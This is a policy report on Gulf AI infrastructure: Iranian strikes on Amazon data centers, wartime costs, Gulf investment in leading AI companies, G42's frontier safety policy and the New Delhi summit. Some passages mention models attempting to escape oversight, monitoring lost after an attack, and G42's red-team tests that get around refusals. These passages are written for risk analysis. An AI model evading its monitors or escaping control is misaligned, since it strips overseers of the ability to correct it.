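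Some of Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain kept working after early March, although Just Security wrote in July that the servers in both countries had been offline since then. AWS said at the end of April that some workloads in the UAE still ran normally, but that it could not reliably support customers' applications there, according to Tom's Hardware. In Bahrain, only one zone was damaged at first, but MongoDB recorded trouble across the whole Bahraini region on March 26 and a complete halt by April 1. Iran also hit Amazon's Bahraini operations again. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* places that strike one day after the Guard Corps threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple by name.

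### The July strikes and the threat to Stargate UAE

The Guard Corps also posted videos threatening to strike Stargate UAE in retaliation for the American role in the war, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything*. No public report describes an attack on the site. Just Security reported that satellite images suggested in July that construction was continuing, though the war had almost certainly slowed it.

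Iran attacked Bahrain's data centers again after a ceasefire broke down in July. It struck Askar, where the telecom company Batelco runs a facility that houses AWS equipment, on July 18 and 21, and Zallaq on July 24, according to ICT Business, which cites ACLED, a non-profit that records armed conflicts. European satellite images showed damage at both places. According to Tom's Hardware, Iranian state media said cruise missiles had "destroyed" an AWS facility in response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin. The attacks showed that Iran would keep treating data centers as targets, though they probably interrupted little work because AWS's Bahraini region had already been out of service for more than three months.

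American and Iranian forces exchanged strikes again around the start of September. That month, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the Abu Dhabi campus, The Straits Times reported. The original plan put all 5 gigawatts on a single ten-square-mile site. The UAE now intends to build a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

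### The cost of war for a 100-megawatt data center

The Carnegie Endowment's model of data center returns ranked the UAE first and the United States second. The model did not include the war, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered separately.

The model estimates the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center over 12 years of operation, plus the value of the business afterward. It subtracts the costs of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes from revenue. An American site is worth roughly $10 billion. Before the war, an Emirati site was worth 3.5% more, or about $350 million, mainly because it opened sooner. Companies took about 22 months to get from project approval to the first running chips in the UAE and about 24 months in the United States.

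Two months can matter this much because a finished site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A delay pushes that income into the future, when it is worth less to an investor, and it can leave money tied up in an idle building. The model then adds three wartime burdens to the Emirati site:

| | Before the war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
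| Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, per year | None | 0.5% of capital cost | 1% of capital cost |
| Value compared with an American site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

Even the short war costs the Emirati site 5.2 percentage points, or about $520 million, mostly because of the delay. In the model, a six-month delay costs an American site $353 million. If the figure is similar in the UAE, the delay alone cancels the Emirati site's entire prewar advantage.

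The other two burdens are smaller. Epoch AI's estimate of $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE implies a capital cost of about $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts. Insurance at 0.5% would cost $19 million a year. Computing equipment makes up about 70% of the capital cost, so a 10% rise in the remaining capital costs adds about $114 million.

These assumptions may be too favorable to the UAE. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. That is ten times the rate in the short-war scenario, although owners may insure only part of a site and prices should fall in quieter months. The scenarios also leave out the cost of fortification. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, quotes a security company's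 estimate that walls and protection for servers could add 5 to 7% to the cost of a data center. The company sells blast-proof panels, so it has a commercial interest.

The prewar advantage was uncertain too. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI risk research organization GovAI, found that total costs were similar in the two countries. It did not account for differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection, which is where Carnegie finds the UAE's advantage. It also noted that nobody had yet built a data center of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE, so Carnegie's 22-month figure depends partly on announced schedules.

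Customer demand could outweigh the financial losses from war. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises the value of a site by about 8.5%. At that ratio, an Emirati site would need to earn 1% more than its American rival to make up for the short war, and less than 5% more to make up for the long one. Some customers might pay that much more, since chips and power are scarce. In the model, war removes the financial reason to prefer Abu Dhabi to Texas, but a company that cannot get enough power in Texas may still build in Abu Dhabi.

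### Whether the build-out survives

*Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper from Rice University's Baker Institute (Alexander, 2026), argues that the Gulf states will remain prominent in AI. Their rulers can decide quickly, electricity is cheap, and their sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion. Alexander adds that a lasting rise in oil prices could leave some Gulf states richer. A government that can pay for its own data centers does not need nervous foreign investors. But Alexander completed the paper in late February, just before the war, and revised it afterward. Most of the advantages it describes are peacetime ones, and the war has damaged two of them, access to foreign talent and a favorable location. Foreign workers can leave, and Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared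 with more than half in Saudi Arabia.

Soliman (2026, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*) argues that Iran tried to create hesitation about the UAE's plans and failed. The companies involved agree. In October, Ruth Berry of Nvidia said the region's AI plans "have not changed" (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Khazna, the G42-backed developer of the Abu Dhabi campus, said it had seen no slowdown in demand. Both companies profit from the build-out, so they would have been unlikely to announce doubts. Nvidia has since lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated Gulf leaders personally. Sam Winter-Levy, a co-author of the Carnegie model, told Hancock (2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*) that he expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but announce fewer new deals.

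Opinion is more divided outside the region. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the war had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf," according to The Next Web. An adviser to data center operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, but some international investors preferred to wait.

New commitments, which are better evidence than statements of confidence, suggest a slower build-out. Amazon, whose sites Iran had bombed, said around the start of September that it would offer up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028. In October, Humain and Nvidia agreed to install about 27,000 chips in the kingdom, starting this year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Humain had advertised plans for 600,000. OpenAI signed new energy, investment and government agreements in Abu Dhabi, according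 to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). The companies are evidently staying, but only a small part of the capacity that Gulf governments have announced has a customer and a date, and Stargate UAE may not have opened yet.

### How much the lost capacity mattered

Iran's attacks knocked out Amazon's servers, with roughly the same effect as a host government cutting their power. AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Some customers lost data because their only copy was on the affected servers. Amazon earned $42.2 billion from cloud services in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace, even though its Bahraini region was down.

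This is a poor guide to what would happen if OpenAI lost a gigawatt of data center capacity. The damaged sites belonged to ordinary cloud regions, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues' 2023 census recorded no AI chips in the UAE regions. Spare AI chips are much harder to find than spare storage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think that hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute would give a country real power if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. They compare such hosts to members of the oil cartel OPEC.

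The Gulf states do not yet have that share. Their influence over AI companies depends on data centers already in use, and announced campuses give them little to withhold. They can still offer new sites on attractive terms, but the war has weakened that offer by making Gulf projects slower, costlier and less certain. A government in this position may hesitate to add safety requirements for fear of losing customers, though it also has a new reason to show that its data centers are secure. In dealings with Washington, however, the UAE's support in the war helped it win easier access to chips.

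### Physical attack and frontier models

A missile that destroys the chips running a dangerous model also stops the model, but the disruption around the attack could expose the model to theft or leave it unmonitored. Staff evacuate, locks and cameras lose power, and firefighters and repair crews enter rooms previously restricted to a few people. Drives holding model weights may survive. If the operator has encrypted them and keeps the keys elsewhere, a thief gets nothing useful, but an operator rushing to copy a model to another country may take shortcuts. The software that monitors the model for misuse or attempts to escape oversight could also be running in the damaged building, and the company would be under pressure to restart the model elsewhere without it. AWS has publicly described damaged buildings and lost customer data but has not mentioned stolen models. Thieves would have more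 reason to target a site full of frontier models.

Attacks on data centers could also widen a war by provoking retaliation. Iran presented one of its July strikes as retaliation for the bombing of a nuclear plant. As governments come to rely on AI for military work, they will have more reason to attack each other's data centers.

The host government would handle much of the response to an attack, because it runs the air defenses, decides who may enter a bombed building and commands the emergency services. It could agree with OpenAI in advance on who shuts a model down, who destroys the encryption keys and which governments get a warning. The UAE's move to dispersed sites makes such planning more urgent because, although one missile would do less damage, guards and inspectors would have more buildings to cover. Gulf officials already want to protect these sites, so discussing their security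 would be an easier way to start a conversation about catastrophic risk than asking to limit what companies train there.

It is unclear whether any AI risk organization has started that conversation. Neither Fattah and colleagues nor Just Security mentions one among those responding to the strikes, though private contacts would not necessarily reach the press. GovAI has studied Emirati data centers, but its published comparison is about their cost. The Carnegie paper comes closer by proposing joint research on AI safety and security and common standards for reporting incidents, but it addresses these proposals to democracies, as part of a coalition meant to reduce reliance on the Gulf. That coalition would leave out the UAE and Bahrain, the two countries where the strikes on Amazon took place.

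## Gulf investment in the leading AI companies

While the Gulf governments negotiated for American chips, their investment funds were buying shares in the companies that use them. The Emirati fund MGX now owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), has invested in Anthropic three times. These stakes are worth many billions of dollars, but Anthropic's detailed listing documents show that the stakes in that company bring almost no formal control.

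### What the funds hold

Abu Dhabi launched MGX with G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as founding partners (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). MGX already had some Anthropic shares when it co-led the company's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and Qatar's QIA was among the significant investors in that round (Anthropic, 2026). QIA had first bought shares in September 2025 (QIA, 2025). Both MGX (The National, 2026) and QIA (Zawya, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*) invested again in May 2026.

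| Company | Date | Amount raised | Gulf state investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | QIA |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX, QIA |
| Anthropic (public listing) | November 2026 | $81 billion | MGX |
| OpenAI | Early 2026 | $122 billion | MGX (co-lead) |
| xAI | Early 2026 | $20 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain |

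Saudi Arabia's Humain announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, 15% of that funding round. The companies and the other funds have generally not said how much each investor paid, but the size of MGX's first fund gives a rough idea of how much MGX could have contributed. The fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that much of this came from outside investors. The four private rounds that MGX joined raised $237 billion, so the whole fund would have covered about a fifth of the total. MGX has spread the fund over at least 14 companies, though it may also have invested money from outside the fund.

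Public figures imply that Abu Dhabi's MGX owns at least 1.5% of Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had a paper gain of about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. The whole holding must be worth more than the gain, so MGX has at least 206 million shares. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares make up 14.6% of the company, which puts MGX's stake at 1.5% or more. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian reports in *Anthropic's record IPO gives Abu Dhabi's MGX a $20 billion paper gain* (2026) that MGX is probably one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic partners such as Amazon.

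Some private Gulf investors invested earlier. In 2024 Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, paid the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX $50 million for some of its Anthropic shares. He now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Anthropic received none of his money because he bought the shares from FTX.

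### Dario Amodei's message to staff

Anthropic turned down Saudi investment in 2024, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. But in July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published parts of it.

Amodei's main reason for seeking Gulf investment was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest and thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. This argument depends on a belief that underlies Anthropic's strategy, that the world is safer with a cautious company among the leaders.

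Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, admitted in a message that Gulf investments would probably enrich dictators. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, but he thought it would be hard to run a company on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success." The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the message with his earlier position that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

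In the parts that WIRED published, Amodei also warned that investors who might fund future rounds would gain some soft power over Anthropic, and that Gulf funds might ask for more than a financial return. He proposed taking as much money as the company could get in narrow, purely financial deals and refusing any further demands.

QIA's first investment came about six weeks later. The announcements of that round and later rounds describe ordinary financial investments, and Anthropic did not list a Saudi state fund among the investors in February 2026. This fits Amodei's plan, although companies rarely publish the side letters that give investors special rights.

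It is less clear that Anthropic needed Gulf money. In February 2026 it named 37 investors besides Microsoft and Nvidia in a round co-led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC. With so many buyers, Anthropic could probably have replaced MGX and QIA, perhaps at a somewhat lower share price. Amodei was writing before those rounds, when he had less reason to expect to raise such sums elsewhere.

### Votes and board seats

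Anthropic's share structure makes it nearly impossible for a Gulf fund to influence the company by electing its directors or outvoting its managers.

Only Class A shares were for sale in Anthropic's November 2026 listing, so the shares MGX bought then carry one vote each. Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other 50.1% through a single Class F share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders would rarely be able to change the result of a shareholder vote.

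Anthropic's general shareholder vote elects only three of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the other four are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees get no financial stake in the company through it. The trustees also choose their own successors. One of the four current trustees is Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank CNAS. He has a formal say in choosing most of Anthropic's board, which MGX does not get by investing billions of dollars.

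A large Class A shareholder could still matter in a close dispute, because if most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their share follows the split among Class A shareholders. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors by themselves, but the trust would keep its majority. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

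This arrangement protects Anthropic's stated mission from investors who want faster profits or a data center in their own country. It would also prevent a shareholder from forcing the company to be more careful. OpenAI and xAI have different structures. MGX may have obtained better terms at OpenAI, where it co-led the round, because lead investors usually negotiate the price and conditions that the others accept.

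### Contracts and data centers

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic through non-voting shares. They are still much more powerful than MGX. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

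Some of the funding was conditional too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google could tie $30 billion to revenue targets. The chipmaker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, a supplier with such a contract can delay money that the company has planned to spend. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

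Gulf investors could get similar power by linking their investments to data centers. Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia in November 2025, a few months before Humain bought its xAI shares. MGX invests in OpenAI, while its founding partner G42 is building Stargate UAE. It is unclear whether either investor made its investment conditional on a data center at home, but each country is now tied to a developer through both an investment and a data center project. The UAE government, for example, could make requests of OpenAI when the company needed capital or when G42 was deciding whether to install more chips.

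MGX is also acquiring compute outside the Gulf. It and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand the company. In France, MGX, the public investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral plan up to 3 gigawatts of capacity, three times the planned size of Stargate UAE, with priority access for Mistral. The French state has authority over the site, but an owner can write security rules or customer checks into its contracts with users. Owning data centers may therefore give an investor more influence over how companies run their models than holding a few percent of Anthropic's shares.

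### The need for the next round

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and funds research on catastrophic AI risk. He said in New Delhi in February 2026 that private investors now have little influence on the AI labs. His remark is relevant to Amodei's concern about soft power, the influence that an investor with no votes can still have over a company that expects to need its money again.

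Anthropic's finances support Tallinn's view. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before its listing, out of $141 billion raised, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. AP's *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026) reported that the listing was the largest ever. Zinner reports that the listing and a private sale of $26 billion in shares to Google, Nvidia and other technology companies brought Anthropic about $117 billion after costs. Only about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30.

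Demand for the shares also far exceeded what any Gulf fund could buy. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the number on offer, or more than $500 billion of stock. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only a part, so true demand was lower. But even a quarter of the reported orders would be more than twice the size of MGX's first fund. A threat by MGX to stay out of the next sale would therefore have put much less pressure on Anthropic in November 2026 than in July 2025.

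The need for capital remains, however. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over the longer term, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases alone at $417 billion. Anthropic expects to pay for much of this from revenue, but if its growth slowed, it would have to raise more money just as other investors were losing confidence. Sovereign wealth funds do not have to return money to clients who want to withdraw it, so they can buy when others are selling. Gulf investors would then have the soft power that Amodei feared.

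Tallinn's remark also applies more to some companies than to others. OpenAI was still preparing for a possible listing in October, according to Varghese, so private investors remain an important source of money for it. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed in June. Shareholders in a listed company can sell at any time, and its managers care about the share price because they pay employees partly in stock. But if MGX sold its shares to another investor, the sale would take no cash from the company and would end whatever influence MGX had.

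### Whether investors have asked for safety measures

MGX said publicly that the May round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research," which includes work on how models arrive at their answers. QIA described Anthropic as a leading AI safety and research company when it first invested. Neither fund presented safety as a condition of its investment, and Anthropic was doing such research long before they became shareholders. Varghese reports that MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI when they reviewed the portfolio in October, but he does not mention any discussion of safety.

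It is unclear whether any Gulf investor has privately asked for a safety measure, or whether any AI risk organization has urged an investor to do so. Supporters of a tougher chip bargain have suggested that Washington invest in safety research alongside Gulf funds. That would pay for useful work but would not require OpenAI or xAI to change how they test or release a model.

A modest request might succeed despite the funds' weak position. An investor about to co-lead a private round could ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests before each major release, or for prompt notice if someone steals model weights. Either would take little extra effort for a developer that already runs the tests and has good security. But a fund with 1.5% of the shares could expect a refusal if it asked a developer to delay a profitable model.

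MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which gives it an unusual reason to want common safety rules. OpenAI may hesitate to spend months on extra testing if its rivals can use the time to overtake it. MGX would lose less from the delay, since its shares in the other two might gain what OpenAI lost. A disaster at one developer, however, could expose all three to lawsuits and restrictions. MGX could ask all three to accept the same outside tests. Competition law would limit what it could arrange among them, and each company would want assurance that MGX was not passing its secrets to the others.

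The outside investors in MGX's fund may object to anything that reduces their returns. The Emirati government could make the request more easily through money it controls directly, and unlike an investment manager, it has a public interest in preventing a catastrophe.

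## G42's frontier safety policy and other Gulf safety work

In February 2025, G42 published a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests its AI models for and what it does if it finds them. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, helped G42 write it. This is the clearest public example of AI risk organizations working with a state-backed company in the Gulf. But the policy covers only G42's own models, which are much less capable than those OpenAI plans to run on G42's chips.

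### The Seoul commitments

G42 wrote its frontier safety policy to fulfill a commitment it made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including two Emirati organizations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). Each signatory agreed to write a safety framework for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce those risks enough. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and G42 released its own four days before that summit opened.

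The commitments are voluntary, and signatories face no fine for breaking them. G42 had other reasons to appear careful, since it wanted American chips and had already accepted Microsoft's standards on responsible AI.

### What G42 tests for

G42's policy has thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes both. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage.

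The policy has no threshold for a model that escapes human control. G42 said in its press release that the thresholds covered "autonomous decision-making risks," but its summary of the policy lists autonomy and manipulation only as possible additions. The policy therefore leaves out a large part of catastrophic risk. Meta's policy was about as narrow in March 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

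G42 tests a model in two stages. It first runs the model on public and in-house benchmarks related to the danger. If the model scores lower on the public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too. Otherwise it runs more detailed tests, in which testers try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by training it further, giving it software tools or getting around its refusals. They may also test in Arabic or Hindi if the model was built for those languages, which is useful because safeguards may work less well outside English.

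The first stage saves a small developer a lot of work. METR groups G42 with companies that had not yet trained frontier models and had promised intensive testing only once their models came close to the frontier. The shortcut is reasonable as long as the benchmarks reflect real danger, but it could miss a specialized model that scores poorly on general biology questions and is very good at designing proteins. In its policy, G42 acknowledges that research on such biological design tools is limited and says it should develop new safeguards for them.

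### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

A model's capabilities determine how well G42 must protect it. The policy has four levels of deployment safeguards against misuse and four levels of security against theft of the model's weights. At the second deployment level, G42 monitors use in real time and filters prompts, and even a determined user should not be able to reliably get advice on making weapons. At the second security level, criminal or state-sponsored groups should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

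G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required deployment level, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required security level. The pause rule is the policy's strongest promise, and several larger companies were less definite. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote in its February 2025 policy that its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold.

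The higher levels are less developed. The third and fourth security levels have almost the same goal, which is to resist concerted theft attempts backed by state programs. G42 also promises to define a more advanced threshold only after a model has reached the first one. By then, it would already have a powerful model and a commercial reason to make the new threshold lenient.

### Comparison with Anthropic's threshold

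Anthropic's rule on weapons is a useful comparison because it describes a similar danger in more detail. The table uses the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in March 2025.

| | G42 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Who receives help | Someone with only introductory biology experience | People with a basic background in science or engineering |
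| How much help | Enough to enable them to develop a weapon | Significant help in obtaining, making or using one |
| Compared with | No baseline in the threshold | What they could do with online resources from 2023, given funding and up to a year |
| Next threshold | To be written after a model reaches the first | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program |
| If safeguards are not ready | Restrict deployment or pause development | Use interim protections, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights |

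Anthropic's rule is easier to test. An evaluator can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only older online resources, then compare how far each gets. Under G42's rule, evaluators would first have to agree on what counts as enabling someone. A model that made a novice much more likely to succeed, but still left them with difficult laboratory steps, would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross G42's.

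Anthropic has also had to apply its rule, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the stronger protections that come with this threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that one week earlier the company had weakened the security standard involved, so that it no longer required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Companies can weaken even a detailed rule when it becomes inconvenient, and G42's executives have the same power to rewrite theirs.

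### How the policy scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic at 34% and OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%.

Most of G42's lead comes from governance, where it scored 38%, second only to Anthropic. It was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers, and it scored highest for promising yearly outside audits. On the other three parts of the assessment alone, which cover how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, G42 would average about 20% and fall to fifth, behind Google DeepMind and Meta.

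G42's third place also deserves less weight because SaferAI helped write the company's policy, as the study discloses. The study's criteria come from an earlier risk management framework by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and others. A company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally write a policy that scored well on SaferAI's test. The researchers published their reasoning for every score, so outsiders can check for favoritism, but the choice of criteria would still help G42.

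The scores also measure what companies promise rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the usual safety documentation, even though it had committed to sharing its test results.

### Who enforces the policy

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the policy. Its four members are G42's top lawyer, the manager in charge of technology risk and two executives who work on responsible AI. The National (2025) reported that Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the board. The board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates possible violations and reports serious ones to the company's executives, who also approve any changes to the policy.

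All four board members work for G42, so they would be badly placed to refuse Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser who controls the company, if a government agency wanted a model that had crossed the cyber threshold. The security levels do not help either, because they are designed to prevent theft, and Tahnoun could get the model without stealing it.

Outside audits could provide a check, especially if G42 published the results. The company promised a compliance audit, an external review of the policy and a transparency report every year. It planned to phase in the policy, with governance and basic security in the first six months, more testing and monitoring in the next six, and continuous improvement after that. On that schedule, the first audit and report were due by about February 2026. They are the best place to look for evidence that G42 has tested a model and acted on the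 result.

There are few signs the policy has changed. In May 2026, G42 still offered it for download on its website without mentioning a new version. Anthropic has revised its policy six times since METR's March 2025 comparison, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The Opus 4 episode shows that frequent revision is not always good, but models have improved so much since February 2025 that a policy from then needs at least a review. The G42 policy's possible additions on autonomy look much more urgent now.

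### The Technology Innovation Institute

TII, a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government, develops the Falcon family of language models. It made the same promise as G42 in Seoul, but in December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the signatories that had not published a framework. That was 19 months after the summit and 10 months after the deadline. The list included five other signatories, among them France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI.

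A safety policy would arguably matter more at TII than at G42. When TII signed the commitments, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said it was committed to making its models open-source, The National (2024) reported. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and keep using it, even if the developer later regrets releasing it. TII therefore has to find dangerous capabilities before it publishes the weights. It could follow G42's policy, which allows for open release only at the lowest security level.

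Falcon models are not at the frontier, so TII's lack of a policy has probably caused little harm so far. But open models improve quickly, and a Falcon model could reach G42's biological threshold before TII has decided how to respond.

### Other footholds in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among 30 countries that nominated experts to the panel advising on the first full International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025. The nominees commented on drafts, while Bengio and the writers decided what went into the report. A seat on the panel gives a government an official who has read the evidence closely, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

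Some technical research also takes place in Abu Dhabi, where researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence helped create Do-Not-Answer, a public set of more than 900 questions that a safe model should refuse to answer. Many concern everyday harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, but the skills needed to test for these refusals are also useful for testing whether a model will help with a weapon.

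The Gulf states have been less involved in government testing. None of them was among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, when it launched in November 2024. G42 has a testing project, the X-Risks Leaderboard, which Finance Middle East describes as covering cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. G42 has an interest in how its own models rank, so its leaderboard cannot replace a public tester. The project could still give a future Emirati institute some tests and trained staff to start with.

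### What the outside help achieved

With help from METR and SaferAI, G42 adopted a pause rule, named the officials responsible for it and promised outside audits. Some much richer companies, such as Amazon and Nvidia, produced policies that scored lower than G42's. TII's record suggests that signing the Seoul commitments was not enough to produce a policy, even for an organization under the same government. Comparing TII with G42 is only weak evidence that outside help matters, because G42 may have asked for advice only after deciding to publish.

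The skeptical view is that G42 gave up almost nothing by adopting the policy. Its models were well below the frontier, so it was unlikely to have to delay a product. G42 can amend the policy whenever it likes, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. Elsewhere, such policies are starting to have legal force. California can fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own safety policies, as Stelling and colleagues describe. The UAE could pass a similar law covering both G42 and TII.

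G42's policy has probably had little effect so far, as skeptics argue. There is no public example of the company delaying or restricting a model because of it. But work on the policy gave METR and SaferAI contacts at the company building Stargate UAE, and G42 now has staff whose job is to understand dangerous capabilities. Those contacts and staff could matter more than the policy itself.

G42's policy would be most useful if it also covered G42's customers. As the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE, G42 could require any company that trains or runs a frontier model there to have a published safety policy and to report serious violations of it. The burden on most customers would be small, because six of the eight American companies that can bring chips into the UAE without a license already have such a policy: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

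## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

G42 promised at the second in a series of international AI summits that it would write its safety policy. The fourth, India's AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi from February 16 to 21, 2026. It was the largest recent attempt to engage a compute host on catastrophic risk. Several AI risk organizations held events there, and ministers from two other compute hosts joined one of these events. But the governments and companies that signed documents in New Delhi promised nothing about catastrophic risk.

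The British government began this series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China and other countries signed a declaration acknowledging that people could lose control of AI. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, dropped the focus on safety in Paris in February 2025, according to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026). India opened its summit to the public and drew 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants, describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

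### The seven working groups

The Indian government divided the summit's work among seven groups, which it called chakras. One, on safe and trusted AI, covered safety, which had been the main subject at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The others covered workers' skills, social empowerment, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources such as compute, and economic growth.

Brazil and Japan led the safety group, which planned to produce a "trusted AI commons" and a global governance framework. The commons is a shared collection of tools for testing models and reducing bias. It appears in the summit's final declaration, but the governance framework does not.

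Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission and was one of the summit's lead organizers, told Transformer that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table." But he said, "The conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park." He accepted that risks remained, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but argued that over two years "the worst has not come true."

Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence against the warnings made at Bletchley, because they were largely about models that did not exist yet. Transformer points out that a week before the New Delhi summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

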